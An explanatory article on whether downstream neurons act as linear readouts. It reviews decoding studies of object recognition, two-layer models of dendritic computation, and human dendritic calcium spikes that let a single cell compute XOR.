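# Dendritic nonlinearities and the assumption that a downstream neuron is a linear readout

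## Why a linear decoder is said to stand in for a downstream neuron

Neuroscientists who record from a brain area often want to know what it represents, for example whether its cells carry the identity of the object an animal is looking at in a form the rest of the brain could use. A common test is to fit a linear decoder, a simple statistical model that multiplies each cell's activity by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. If the decoder can identify the object from the recordings, researchers take this as evidence that the area represents object identity. Linear decoders are popular partly because they need little data, but the usual justification is that a neuron receiving the area's output performs the same sum and comparison, so the decoder can stand in for it.

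Research on dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its inputs, suggests that treating a neuron as a linear readout is too simple. There is a similar argument for using linear decoders on transformers, the artificial networks behind current language models, since their components read a shared vector through linear maps.

### Neurons, populations and decoders

A neuron receives signals from other neurons at contacts called synapses, which are mostly on its dendrites. Each signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's membrane, and the change spreads along the dendrite to the cell body. When the voltage there passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse that lasts about a millisecond. The spike travels along an output fibre to synapses on other neurons, which are downstream of the first.

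The standard simplification is the point neuron, which has no dendritic branches and sums all its inputs in one place. *Neural networks for perceptual processing* (Gurney, 2007) describes a version in which each input xᵢ has a positive or negative weight wᵢ, the cell forms the sum a = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and a squashing function turns a into an output between 0 and 1. The squashing function is nonlinear, but it always rises with a, so the output exceeds a given level exactly when a exceeds some threshold θ. For yes-or-no decisions, a point neuron is therefore a linear readout, meaning a weighted sum of inputs compared with a threshold.

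Many neurons in an area respond to the same object to different degrees, and the pattern of activity across them is the population code. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe each pattern as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. With 200 neurons, the response to a particular cat is a point with 200 coordinates. A linear readout divides this space with a flat boundary. Its weights set the boundary's tilt, and its threshold sets the boundary's position.

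A linear decoder is a linear readout fitted by an experimenter. The main text on interpreting one is Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, whose running example is a decoder that labels brain activity as "cat" or "dog". A fitting procedure chooses the weights that label one set of recordings most accurately, and the experimenter then tests them on recordings the procedure didn't use. A real neuron would have to get its weights another way, presumably by learning, but it would perform the same operation.

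### The argument and its premises

The argument that a linear decoder is the right test because a downstream neuron could carry it out (call it readout plausibility) has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Information in a brain area is explicit if the next neuron can extract it in one step.
2. The next neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and compares it with a threshold.
3. So the explicit information in an area is the linearly decodable information.

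Kriegeskorte and Douglas find it attractive to use decoding operations that single neurons can implement. They infer from successful linear decoding that a downstream neuron could read out the information, provided it receives input from enough of the pattern, and they call information open to such direct readout explicit. Misaki and colleagues put this more strongly, describing linearly decodable information as "directly available" in a passage that Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein quote in *Decoding the Brain* (2017). In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2026), Pohl, Walker and colleagues report that researchers still often restrict themselves to linear decoders because they assume that a single downstream neuron or layer can read what such a decoder reads.

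The conclusion equates "linearly decodable" with "explicit", and the inference in each direction requires a different reading of premise 2. Inferring "explicit" from "linearly decodable" requires only that a neuron can compute a weighted sum and a threshold, whatever else it can do. The reverse inference requires that the neuron can compute nothing more. Researchers rely on this stronger reading when they take a linear decoder's failure as a sign that the information is in a format the next neuron cannot use.

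Kriegeskorte and Douglas do not commit to the stronger reading. They include radial basis function decoding among the operations a single neuron can implement. This is a nonlinear readout in which the response peaks at one preferred pattern and falls off with distance from it in every direction. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by Kriegeskorte, describes the strong assumption that the brain can do linear but not nonlinear decoding, and notes that it may be too restrictive because single neurons can perform nonlinear operations. If stretches of dendrite combine their own inputs nonlinearly before the cell body adds up the results, the strong reading is hard to defend, but the weak one mostly holds.

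Baker and colleagues also suggest that linear decoding may not be restrictive enough. Connections in the brain are sparse, so a decoder that draws on every recorded cell may use a combination of inputs that no actual neuron receives.

### What a linear readout cannot compute

Two classes of activity patterns are linearly separable if some choice of weights and threshold θ puts the weighted sum at or above θ for every pattern in one class and below θ for every pattern in the other. Many simple distinctions do not meet this condition. The simplest is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

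Suppose one upstream neuron fires when there is a light on the left and another fires when there is a light on the right. Between them they carry everything needed to tell whether exactly one light is on. For a downstream point neuron to signal this, its weights and threshold would have to meet four conditions:

| Left (x₁) | Right (x₂) | Exactly one on? | Condition on the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
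| 0 | 0 | no | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. The top row requires θ to be positive, so 2θ is greater than θ, and w₁ + w₂ must be too. But the bottom row requires the sum to be less than θ. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so XOR is not linearly separable.

The geometry gives the same result. The two "yes" points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have the same midpoint as the two "no" points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), namely (½, ½). The weighted sum at a midpoint is the average of the sums at the two ends, so the sum at (½, ½) would have to be at or above θ because both "yes" sums are, and below θ because both "no" sums are, which is impossible.

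Two layers of point neurons can solve the problem. One neuron with both weights at 1 and a threshold of ½ detects "at least one light", another with the same weights and a threshold of 1½ detects "both lights", and a third subtracts the second signal from the first. According to the readout-plausibility argument, the two upstream neurons contain the XOR information but don't make it explicit, because extracting it takes two steps. This argument assumes that each neuron performs one step of weighted summation. If a single cell could compute XOR on its own, the same information would count as explicit under premise 1, but a linear decoder would still miss it.

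### Object identity in the retina and the temporal lobe

The best-known use of this argument is in the study of object recognition. In primates, visual information passes from the retina through the primary visual cortex (V1) and further areas to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many cells respond to complex shapes such as faces. In *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005) showed two monkeys 77 grey-scale pictures from eight groups, including human faces, vehicles and foods, while recording spikes at more than 300 sites in IT. Using 256 of those sites, a linear decoder identified the correct group 94% of the time (chance was 12.5%) and the individual picture 72% of the time (chance was 1.3%). With more than 64 sites, nonlinear classifiers did no better. Hung and colleagues noted that real downstream neurons could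 in theory match this performance on a single viewing by computing a weighted sum of spikes.

The decoder differs from a single neuron in at least two ways. It consisted of eight separate linear readouts, one per group, followed by a step that chose the largest result, and a brain would need an additional mechanism to make that choice. It also took four spike counts from each site, one for each 50 milliseconds, so spikes from the same cell could be weighted differently depending on when they arrived. A simpler version of the test avoided this second problem by using only the spikes from one window of 12.5 milliseconds, and the decoder still reached 70% accuracy on the eight groups.

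The headline figures come from new showings of the same 77 pictures, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain why that kind of test provides little evidence about format. Any two images produce different patterns in the retina too, so a decoder trained on them will usually recognise them again from retinal activity. Using more pictures does not solve this, because a linear decoder has one adjustable weight for every cell, and in a space with n axes, a flat boundary can divide up to n + 1 points in general position into any two groups. The human retina sends its signals out through about a million cells, so some set of weights would almost certainly separate any few hundred cat and dog pictures by category from retinal activity. But no flat boundary there also works for other cats and dogs, and an experimenter can find that out only by testing the decoder on animals it has not been trained on.

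By this standard, Hung and colleagues' further tests provide the stronger evidence. When they trained the decoder on 70% of the pictures and tested it on the rest, it did only slightly worse. When they trained it on objects at one size and position and tested it at others, accuracy dropped by less than ten percentage points. They expected that a decoder could also distinguish the pictures using V1 activity, but that it would not generalize to new positions.

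In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) describe each face as a curved surface in the space of retinal activity, traced out as the face turns, moves or changes size. The surfaces of two different faces never touch, so the information about which face is present is intact. But they wind around each other like two crumpled sheets of paper, so no flat boundary fits between them. DiCarlo and Cox call such surfaces tangled, and in their view the job of the visual areas between the retina and IT is to untangle them. A linear readout can then tell the faces apart, and it is easy to implement in one plausible neuronal step, "a thresholded sum over weighted synapses".

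A picture of a black cat on a white background and its photographic negative average, pixel by pixel, to a uniform grey. A picture of a black dog on a white background and its negative average to the same grey. No weighting of pixel brightness can accept both cats and reject both dogs, for the same reason that no weighting solves XOR.

To illustrate untangling, DiCarlo and Cox simulated the responses of 500 V1 cells and 500 IT cells to two faces. The two faces' surfaces were tangled in the simulated V1 but not in the simulated IT. Because DiCarlo and Cox gave the IT cells suitable tuning, modelled on recordings, the simulation shows what an untangled code looks like but not how the brain produces one from an image. Better evidence is that classifiers that succeed on real IT recordings fail on a simulated V1 population of the same size.

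Untangling also takes time. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) found that for many difficult images, the answer becomes linearly decodable from IT only 150 to 200 milliseconds after the image appears. They attribute the delay to signals looping back through the circuit. Whether information is explicit in an area can therefore depend on when its activity is measured.

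*Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) applies a new measure of linear decodability to the size and position of objects. It finds that the measure rises from raw pixels to V4, an intermediate visual area, and again to inferior temporal cortex (IT). The measure translates directly into the number of neurons a downstream reader would need for a given accuracy.

### Why the decoder needs some limit

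Information about the outside world cannot increase as it passes from one stage of processing to the next. Pohl and colleagues note that later visual areas therefore carry at most as much information about an object's category as earlier ones, and that researchers with sophisticated enough models can decode category from early visual areas. A test for the mere presence of information would therefore rank the retina at least as high as IT. Baker and colleagues point out that a specialised nonlinear decoder could find object identity in the retina, and that the rest of the visual system is such a decoder. Without a limit on the decoder, every stage from the retina onwards would trivially count as representing objects.

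Measurements can distinguish the amount of information neurons carry from its format. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* estimates how much information single neurons carry about an object's identity across 23 views of it, then separately tests how well a linear decoder can label those views. Linear separability increases from V1 to a higher visual area called LL.

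A decoder's flexibility needs some limit, but this does not show that the decoder should be linear. Scarce data is one reason to keep a decoder simple. Another is that a flexible decoder may do the interesting computation itself, as Kamitani and Tong warned in an early brain-imaging study, and the result may then reflect the tuning of the algorithm instead of the tuning of the cells. Both reasons favour simple decoders in general. Only readout plausibility favours the weighted sum and threshold in particular, and that argument depends on premise 2.

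### Could use and does use

Ritchie and colleagues object to a further inference often drawn from decoding results, which they call the decoder's dictum. It holds that if information can be decoded from a pattern of activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They accept that linear decoders are biologically plausible but argue that this is not enough to support the inference, because linear decoders are "informationally greedy". The fitting procedure exploits any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

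The main examples come from functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue. Decoders applied to these scans recover the direction of visual motion better from V1 than from V5/MT+, although V5/MT+ is the area specialised for motion. In one cited study, accuracy was 86% in V1 and 65% in V5/MT+. A failure to decode can also mislead, since MRI decoding found no signals about face identity in a part of the macaque brain where recordings from single cells show strong ones.

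Part of the problem is that an fMRI decoder takes blood-oxygen signals from blocks of tissue as its input, and no neuron does. A decoder that uses spikes avoids this problem, but there is still no guarantee that any downstream neuron has the weights the experimenter found. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this about their own result.

The objection is that a neuron's ability to extract a signal does not show that the brain uses it, and this would hold even if every neuron were a perfect point neuron. Experiments that intervene on the activity can help test whether the brain uses a signal. Pohl and colleagues cite work in which stimulating motion-sensitive cells in a monkey's visual cortex biased the direction of motion that the animal reported. Premise 2 concerns what one cell can do with its inputs. Knowing exactly which signals the brain uses would not settle whether a single neuron can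 extract XOR, because testing that requires looking at the cell and its dendrites.

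## The hippocampal pyramidal cell modelled as a two-layer network

Much of the research on what dendrites compute concerns pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex and the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe that supports memory. Short basal dendrites spread around the cell body. A longer apical trunk extends away from it, with thin side branches called obliques and a cluster of branches at the far end called the tuft. A typical cell has around 10,000 synapses on tens to hundreds of branches.

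If the voltage changes from all these synapses added up on their way to the cell body, a synapse's position would affect only its weight, and the cell would still be a point neuron. In 2003, Poirazi, Brannon and Mel proposed instead that each thin branch of a pyramidal cell in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, applies a nonlinearity to the sum of its own inputs, and the cell body then adds up the results. In this model, the cell has the same two-layer structure as a small artificial neural network.

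### How a branch becomes nonlinear

Most excitatory synapses release glutamate, which acts on two main kinds of channel in the dendrite's membrane. AMPA receptors open when glutamate binds to them. NMDA receptors need glutamate too, but at the cell's resting voltage a magnesium ion blocks the pore. Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026), in *Local processors*, describe how this block makes a branch sensitive to inputs that arrive together. As the input to one stretch of branch gets stronger, the response goes through four stages:

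1. A few synapses become active. Current flows in through their AMPA receptors and raises the local voltage slightly. Magnesium still blocks most of the NMDA receptors, so the effects of the synapses roughly add.
2. More synapses nearby become active at about the same time. The voltage rises far enough to push magnesium out of some NMDA receptors.
3. Current through the unblocked receptors raises the voltage further, which unblocks more of them. This feedback produces a dendritic spike, which lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds and spreads only about 30 micrometres along the branch.
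4. Further input adds little. The current through an open channel is proportional to the gap between the membrane voltage and a fixed reversal voltage, which is about 0 millivolts for these receptors. At a resting voltage of −65 millivolts the gap is 65 millivolts, but once the branch has reached −15 it is only 15.

As its input increases, the branch's response therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is shallow at first, then steep, then nearly flat. Sodium and calcium channels can also generate dendritic spikes. Sodium spikes are local and last a few milliseconds, while calcium spikes start in the apical dendrite and can spread through much of the cell.

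### The two-layer formula

The two-layer description puts this curve into a formula:

output = g( Σⱼ aⱼ s( Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ ) )

- xᵢ is the activity of input i, for example 1 if that upstream neuron is firing and 0 if it is not.
- wᵢⱼ is the strength of input i's synapses on branch j, and is 0 if it has none there.
- s is the branch's nonlinearity, usually the S-shaped curve above. It acts on the total input to each branch.
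- aⱼ is the weight of branch j's influence on the cell body.
- g turns the sum at the cell body into the cell's output, either a firing rate or a yes-or-no decision.

If s(u) = u, the two sums merge into one in which each input has a single weight, Σⱼ aⱼwᵢⱼ, and the cell is a point neuron. A cell with only one branch is also just a linear readout if s always rises, for the same reason as a point neuron with a squashing function. To compute more than a linear readout can, the cell needs at least two places where inputs add up separately, with a nonlinearity between at least one of them and the cell body.

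### Predicting the firing of a simulated cell

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel tested the description on a detailed computer simulation. They divided the reconstructed shape of a CA1 cell into small compartments and gave these the channels known from such cells. The model's entry in ModelDB, an archive of neuron simulations, is titled *CA1 pyramidal neuron* and lists ten currents, along with NMDA receptors and receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA. In one study they stimulated pairs of sites, with single shocks or with trains of 50 pulses a second, and measured the voltage at the cell body. A sum of nonlinear branch responses described the results best. In a companion study they compared the cell's firing rates with the predictions of a two-layer and a one-layer network, and concluded that the two-layer network described the cell better.

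But the one-layer network also did fairly well. Tzilivaki, Kastellakis and Poirazi (2019) found the same thing in basket cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, and explain why in *Challenging the point neuron dogma*. They simulated eight of these cells and activated between 2 and 60 synapses in over 10,000 spatial arrangements. With such a wide range, most of the variation in firing comes from the number of active synapses, which any weighted sum captures.

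The harder test keeps the number of active synapses fixed and varies only their locations. With 60 active synapses, the two-layer network explained on average about 80% of the variance in firing rate across the eight cells, and the linear network about 50%. In the cell where both did worst, they explained 62% and 29%. The linear network had information about location, because it had a separate input for each branch, but it did worse because it could only add those inputs together.

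Simulations of basket cells also show that s can differ between branches of the same cell. Some branches produced sodium spikes and responded more than linearly, while others responded less than linearly. As a result, scattered inputs made the cells fire more than grouped inputs did, the opposite of the pattern in pyramidal cell models.

### Stimulating two sites on a living cell

A good fit to a simulated cell shows only that the formula summarises the simulation. But the two-layer description also predicts that in real neurons, two inputs combine nonlinearly if they arrive on the same branch and add linearly if they arrive on different branches.

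Polsky, Mel and Schiller (2004), in *Computational subunits in thin dendrites of pyramidal cells*, tested this in slices of rat cortex. They filled pyramidal cells with a dye that made the dendrites visible and placed two fine stimulating electrodes next to chosen branches. Each electrode activated synapses on a stretch of dendrite only 3 to 8 micrometres long. They stimulated the sites separately, then together, and compared the joint response at the cell body with the sum of the separate responses.

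When the sites were 20 to 40 micrometres apart on the same branch, weak inputs added linearly. Once the response at the cell body reached about 3.3 millivolts, the joint response jumped to roughly two and a half times the sum of the individual responses. With strong inputs it fell slightly below the sum, often because one site had already triggered a local spike on its own. When the sites were on different branches, the responses added almost linearly over most of the range, but slightly exceeded the sum for very strong inputs.

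Drugs that block NMDA receptors removed the excess in seven of ten cells and reduced it by about 80% in the other three, which fits the mechanism described above. The excess also required the two inputs to arrive within about 40 milliseconds of each other.

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel had treated each thin branch as one subunit, but Polsky and colleagues found that inputs more than 80 micrometres apart on the same branch added linearly. The subunit is better described as a stretch of a few tens of micrometres that can lie anywhere along a branch, so a long branch may contain several. Polsky and colleagues' experiment was limited because the cells were not firing and no more than two sites were active at a time, whereas a cell in a working brain receives input on many branches at once.

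### Where branches stop acting independently

The formula assumes that activity on one branch does not alter the nonlinearity of another. Eberhardt, Herz and Häusler (2019), in *Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits*, tested this assumption on the CA1 cell model from 2003. They stimulated two branches with strengths p and q and looked for the combinations that produced the same voltage at the cell body. In a two-layer neuron the response is g(f₁(p) + f₂(q)), where f₁ and f₂ are the responses of the two branches. The response is constant when f₁(p) + f₂(q) is constant, so the curve of equal responses depends on the branches but not on g. For a point neuron the curve is a straight line. Two such curves are enough to determine f₁ and f₂, and a third tests whether the two-layer description holds.

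The two-layer description held for every pair of branches that Eberhardt and colleagues tested on the part of the apical dendrite nearer the cell body, with errors below 4%. Many of those branches were close to linear, though, and most of them could be merged into a single linear subunit. In the tuft, the description failed for brief inputs, with errors mostly above 25%, because calcium currents there shift the threshold of one branch when another is active. When they blocked those currents, the description worked nearly as well in the tuft as elsewhere.

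Whether the two-layer description breaks down depends on the timescale. It was accurate for firing rates measured over half a second of irregular input, even in the tuft, and the point neuron was not. ModelDB's *Mechanisms underlying subunit independence in pyramidal neuron dendrites* describes further support from Behabadi and Mel's (2014) simulation of a cortical pyramidal cell. Each dendrite's own inputs predicted its output almost perfectly, even though the cell's spikes also travel back into the dendrites and could have carried signals between them.

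### A task for two branches

Suppose a downstream cell should respond to a fruit only when it has its normal colour. Input 1 signals yellow, input 2 a banana shape, input 3 a strawberry shape and input 4 red. The cell must fire for a yellow banana {1, 2} and a red strawberry {3, 4}, but not for a yellow strawberry {1, 3} or a red banana {2, 4}. This is a simple example of the feature-binding problem, in which a response depends on which features occur together.

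A point neuron would need weights and a threshold θ that satisfy four conditions:

- w₁ + w₂ ≥ θ
- w₃ + w₄ ≥ θ
- w₁ + w₃ < θ
- w₂ + w₄ < θ

Adding the top two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ ≥ 2θ. Adding the bottom two gives w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ < 2θ. These cannot both be true, so no point neuron can do the task, whether its weights are positive or negative. *All neurons can perform linearly non-separable computations* (Cazé, 2022) gives this proof with the inputs numbered differently. The proof for XOR has the same form, but XOR requires the cell to stop firing when an extra input switches on, and this task does not.

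A cell with two spiking branches solves this problem. Inputs 1 and 2 connect to branch A, and inputs 3 and 4 connect to branch B, all with a weight of 1. Each branch produces a dendritic spike if its total input is at least 2, and otherwise contributes nothing. Each spike adds 1 at the cell body, and the cell fires if the sum there is at least 1.

| Active inputs | Should fire? | Input to A | Input to B | Sum at cell body |
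|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | yes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 4 | yes | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 4 | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A single cell with two such branches could extract the information from these four inputs, but a linear decoder could not. This contradicts the strong reading of premise 2, that a neuron can compute only a weighted sum and a threshold. The weak reading still holds, because a cell whose branches stay in the shallow, roughly linear part of their range computes a weighted sum.

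### Dendrites that do not spike

Many neurons have dendrites that produce no spikes. These passive dendrites are still nonlinear, because strong input saturates them. Take a small patch of dendrite with a resting voltage of −65 millivolts and a reversal voltage of 0. Let G be the conductance of its open synaptic channels, L the conductance through which current leaks out, and D the rise in voltage. The voltage settles when the current in equals the current out:

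G(65 − D) = L·D, so D = 65·G / (G + L)

If G equals L, the voltage rises by 32.5 millivolts. Doubling the input increases the total rise to about 43 millivolts, rather than the 65 that simple addition would give.

Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin (2013), in *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions*, showed that saturation of this kind is enough. For the fruit task, inputs that should not fire the cell together go on the same branch, so 1 and 3 go on branch A and 2 and 4 on branch B. Each branch passes on its total input up to a ceiling of 1, and the cell fires when the branches' combined output reaches 2. A yellow banana activates both branches, so the output reaches 2 and the cell fires. A yellow strawberry activates both inputs on branch A, which still passes on only 1, so the cell stays silent.

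This cell also fires for {1, 4} and {2, 3}, which are two colours with no shape and two shapes with no colour. The version of the problem that Cazé and colleagues study rules these out too. A passive cell can still solve it if some inputs reach both a saturating dendrite and a linear region near the cell body. One set of weights that works is 0, 2, 1 and 1 for inputs 1 to 4 near the cell body, and 4, 0, 2 and 2 on the dendrite, with a ceiling of 4 on the dendrite and a firing threshold of 6:

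| Active inputs | Should fire? | Near cell body | Dendrite, after ceiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | yes | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3, 4 | yes | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1, 3 | no | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2, 4 | no | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 4 | no | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2, 3 | no | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Cazé and colleagues also counted how many more functions a model neuron can compute when it has a single nonlinear subunit. They considered only functions that excitatory inputs can produce, and treated functions as the same if they differ only in how the inputs are labelled. With four inputs, either a spiking or a saturating subunit adds three functions that no point neuron can compute. A spiking subunit adds 89 with five inputs and more than 9,000 with six. With enough subunits of either kind, the neuron can compute every function in this class.

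Spiking branches have an advantage over saturating ones because a single spiking branch can make the cell fire when it detects the right combination of inputs, while saturating branches have to work together. For some functions, the number of saturating branches needed may grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while the number of spiking branches grows only linearly.

For a more realistic test, Cazé and colleagues simulated a cerebellar stellate cell, a small inhibitory neuron, with passive dendrites. They divided 400 inputs into four groups and put two groups on each of two dendrites. When two groups were active, the cell fired significantly more often if they were on different dendrites than if they shared one, although the number of incoming spikes was the same. The difference is in the probability of firing, so the cell only approximates the yes-or-no function.

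Cazé's later paper extends the argument to cells too compact for their dendrites to have separate voltages. His model gives the whole cell one voltage but divides the synapses into two groups, each with an upper limit on its conductance. Two active inputs let in about twice as much current when they are in different groups, because they reach both limits instead of one. He predicts that many granule cells, tiny neurons in the cerebellum, can solve the binding task.

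He reports no recordings, so the "all neurons" in his title describes what such a mechanism would permit. The computations a cell can perform on chosen inputs may matter little when it receives its usual ones. In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* (2018), adding the inputs linearly captured the voltage of a simulated granule cell with 95% accuracy when the inputs resembled those in a living animal.

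### Functions a two-layer neuron cannot compute

In a two-layer neuron, each branch can combine only the inputs that reach it. Suppose again that inputs 1 and 3 reach only branch A, and inputs 2 and 4 only branch B. Let A₁ be branch A's contribution at the cell body when input 1 is its only active input, and define A₃, B₂ and B₄ in the same way. The stricter binding task requires A₁ + B₂ and A₃ + B₄ to be at or above θ, and A₁ + B₄ and A₃ + B₂ to be below it. The first two sums must therefore total at least 2θ and the last two less than 2θ, but both totals equal A₁ + A₃ + B₂ + B₄. This is the same contradiction as before, and it holds whatever the shape of the branches' nonlinearity. The task needs different wiring, such as inputs 1 and 2 on the same branch, or inputs that contact more than one branch. Whether a real neuron can read out a given combination therefore depends on where each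 input fibre makes its synapses.

A second restriction rules out XOR, however many branches the cell has. If all the weights are excitatory and s and g never fall as their input grows, switching on another input can never lower the cell's output. XOR requires the output to fall, because the cell must fire for either input alone but not for both together.

With negative weights, one branch could detect "left but not right" and another "right but not left". But each upstream neuron would then have to excite one branch and inhibit the other, and a given neuron's synapses are generally either all excitatory or all inhibitory. The circuit would therefore need an extra inhibitory neuron to reverse the sign, which adds a step. The alternative is a branch whose response falls again when its input gets too strong, as happens in some human dendrites.

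The formula also adds up a branch's inputs without regard to their order along the branch. Behabadi, Polsky and colleagues (2012), in *Location-Dependent Excitatory Synaptic Interactions in Pyramidal Neuron Dendrites*, found that two inputs to the same dendrite affect each other asymmetrically, depending on how far each is from the cell body and from the other. Real branches can therefore distinguish some input patterns that the two-layer formula treats as identical.

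### How many patterns a cell can learn

Single tasks like feature binding show that dendrites add computational power, but not how much. One way to measure the gain is to find the longest list of random input patterns, each with a random "yes" or "no" label, that a model neuron can classify correctly.

In *Impact of dendritic non-linearities on the computational capabilities of neurons*, Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues (2024) did this for a two-layer neuron with only excitatory weights. They represented inhibition as fixed thresholds on the branches and at the cell body, and took the shape of s from Polsky and colleagues' measurements. When half the inputs are active and half the labels are "yes", a large point neuron with excitatory weights can learn at most about one pattern per synapse.

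The two-layer neuron exceeded this limit. Lauditi and colleagues trained one with 999 synapses on 27 branches, using a standard machine-learning method that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors. It learned more than one pattern per synapse, and it needed fewer training steps than the point neuron on lists that both could learn. Because the two neurons had the same number of synapses, the gain came from the branches, and it depends on the inputs reaching the curved part of s. When the inhibitory threshold on the branches is close to zero, the branches operate in their linear range and the capacity falls to that of a point neuron.

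The size of the gain is less certain. Mathematical analysis gave higher capacities than training achieved, but these were upper bounds for cells with very many branches. The gap widened as the branch threshold rose. The gain also depends on how many branches can act independently. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes simulations in which a human cell could generate about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. Treated as a two-layer network, the human cell would have the larger storage capacity.

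As well as memorising random lists better, the two-layer neuron made fewer errors than the linear one on new images when separating odd from even handwritten digits, or birds from ships. It also tolerated more noise in its inputs and synapses.

All of these results assume that the cell receives a signal when its output is wrong. In the cerebellum, this signal could come from the climbing fibre, a separate input to Purkinje cells whose activity correlates with movement errors. Lauditi and colleagues consider such a signal more speculative for cortical pyramidal cells.

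## Human cortical dendrites and the exclusive-or function

A two-layer neuron with only excitatory inputs cannot compute XOR if its branches respond more strongly to more input, because XOR requires the cell to stop firing when a second input switches on. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) found dendrites in the human cortex whose spikes are largest when the input is only just strong enough to trigger them, and shrink as the input grows. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* lists XOR among the computations that human pyramidal cells can perform. But Gidon and colleagues showed the XOR response to two input pathways only in a simulated cell, although they measured the shrinking spikes in real ones.

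### Recordings from surgical tissue

The tissue came from operations on 27 people with epilepsy and three with brain tumours. It lay outside the seizure focus or the tumour, so Gidon and colleagues presumed it was healthy. They cut it into slices about a third of a millimetre thick and kept them alive for up to 24 hours.

The recordings came from pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3, near the cortical surface. These layers are disproportionately thick in humans. The cell bodies lay about 850 micrometres deep on average, and their apical dendrites reached almost to the surface. A steady voltage falls to about 37% of its size with every 195 micrometres it travels along these dendrites. At that rate, only about 6% of a voltage change 550 micrometres away would reach the cell body, so distant synapses would have little influence unless the dendrite amplified their signals.

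To look for amplification, Gidon and colleagues placed one electrode on the cell body and another on the apical dendrite of the same cell. They injected a steady current through one and measured the voltage at both. When the dendritic electrode was close to the cell body, current through it made the cell body fire, and the spike travelled back into the dendrite. When it was farther away, on average 323 micrometres from the cell body, the current often triggered spikes that began in the dendrite. In 27 of 39 cells these came in trains, at about five per second. Similar currents in rodent cells of the same type evoke at most one dendritic spike, at the start of the current.

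Gidon and colleagues used two drugs to help identify the ions that carry the current. Tetrodotoxin, which blocks sodium channels, did not stop the dendritic spikes in any of four cells. Cadmium, which blocks calcium channels, abolished the spikes in all five cells tested. The spikes returned in the three cells that the team recorded for long enough after washing out the cadmium. They named the spikes dendritic calcium action potentials (dCaAPs). They also found dCaAPs in four cells from the tumour patients, which suggests that epilepsy does not cause them.

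### A spike that shrinks as its input grows

The spikes a neuron sends along its axon are all-or-none, so above threshold they have nearly the same height however strong the input is. The height of an NMDA spike in a thin dendritic branch varies more, but it levels off when the input is strong. The height of a dCaAP instead falls as the input increases above threshold.

Gidon and colleagues measured this in 12 dendrites by raising the injected current in steps and noting the height of the first dCaAP at each step. If r is the current divided by the smallest current that triggers a dCaAP, and A is the height at that threshold, their fit corresponds to:

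height = A · exp( −(r − 1) / 0.39 ), for r ≥ 1

At threshold, dCaAPs averaged 44 millivolts in height and ranged from 13 to 67 across cells. The formula gives 60% of the threshold height when the current is 20% above threshold, and 8% when it is twice the threshold. Spikes at the cell body fit the same kind of curve with a constant of 82 instead of 0.39, so doubling the current lowers them by only about 1%. The dCaAPs also became wider as the current increased, but not enough to make up for the lost height.

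A separate simulation suggests why dCaAPs shrink as input gets stronger. Gidon and colleagues modelled a patch of dendrite with calcium channels and with potassium channels that open in response to both voltage and calcium. Potassium flows out through the potassium channels and brings the voltage back down. The simulated dCaAPs shrank much as the recorded ones did, and they shrank more when the patch cleared calcium more slowly. Gidon and colleagues could not reproduce the effect without the potassium channels' sensitivity to calcium and voltage.

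### How a falling response gives XOR

The task is again to signal that exactly one of two lights is on. Suppose the left and right lights each drive a pathway that delivers 1.1 times the threshold current to the same stretch of dendrite, and that the currents add. The dendrite's output counts as "yes" if the dCaAP reaches at least half its maximum height.

| Left | Right | Total input (r) | Height as a share of A | Answer |
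|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.77 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.77 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.05 | no |

Either pathway alone produces a sum near the peak of the curve, and the two together overshoot it. Both weights are positive, and the dendrite adds its inputs as a linear readout does. However, a linear readout outputs "yes" for every sum above its threshold, whereas this dendrite outputs "yes" only for sums between 1 and about 1.27 (where the height has fallen by half). In the space of input patterns, it therefore has two parallel flat boundaries instead of one. The two "yes" patterns lie between them, with one "no" pattern on each side.

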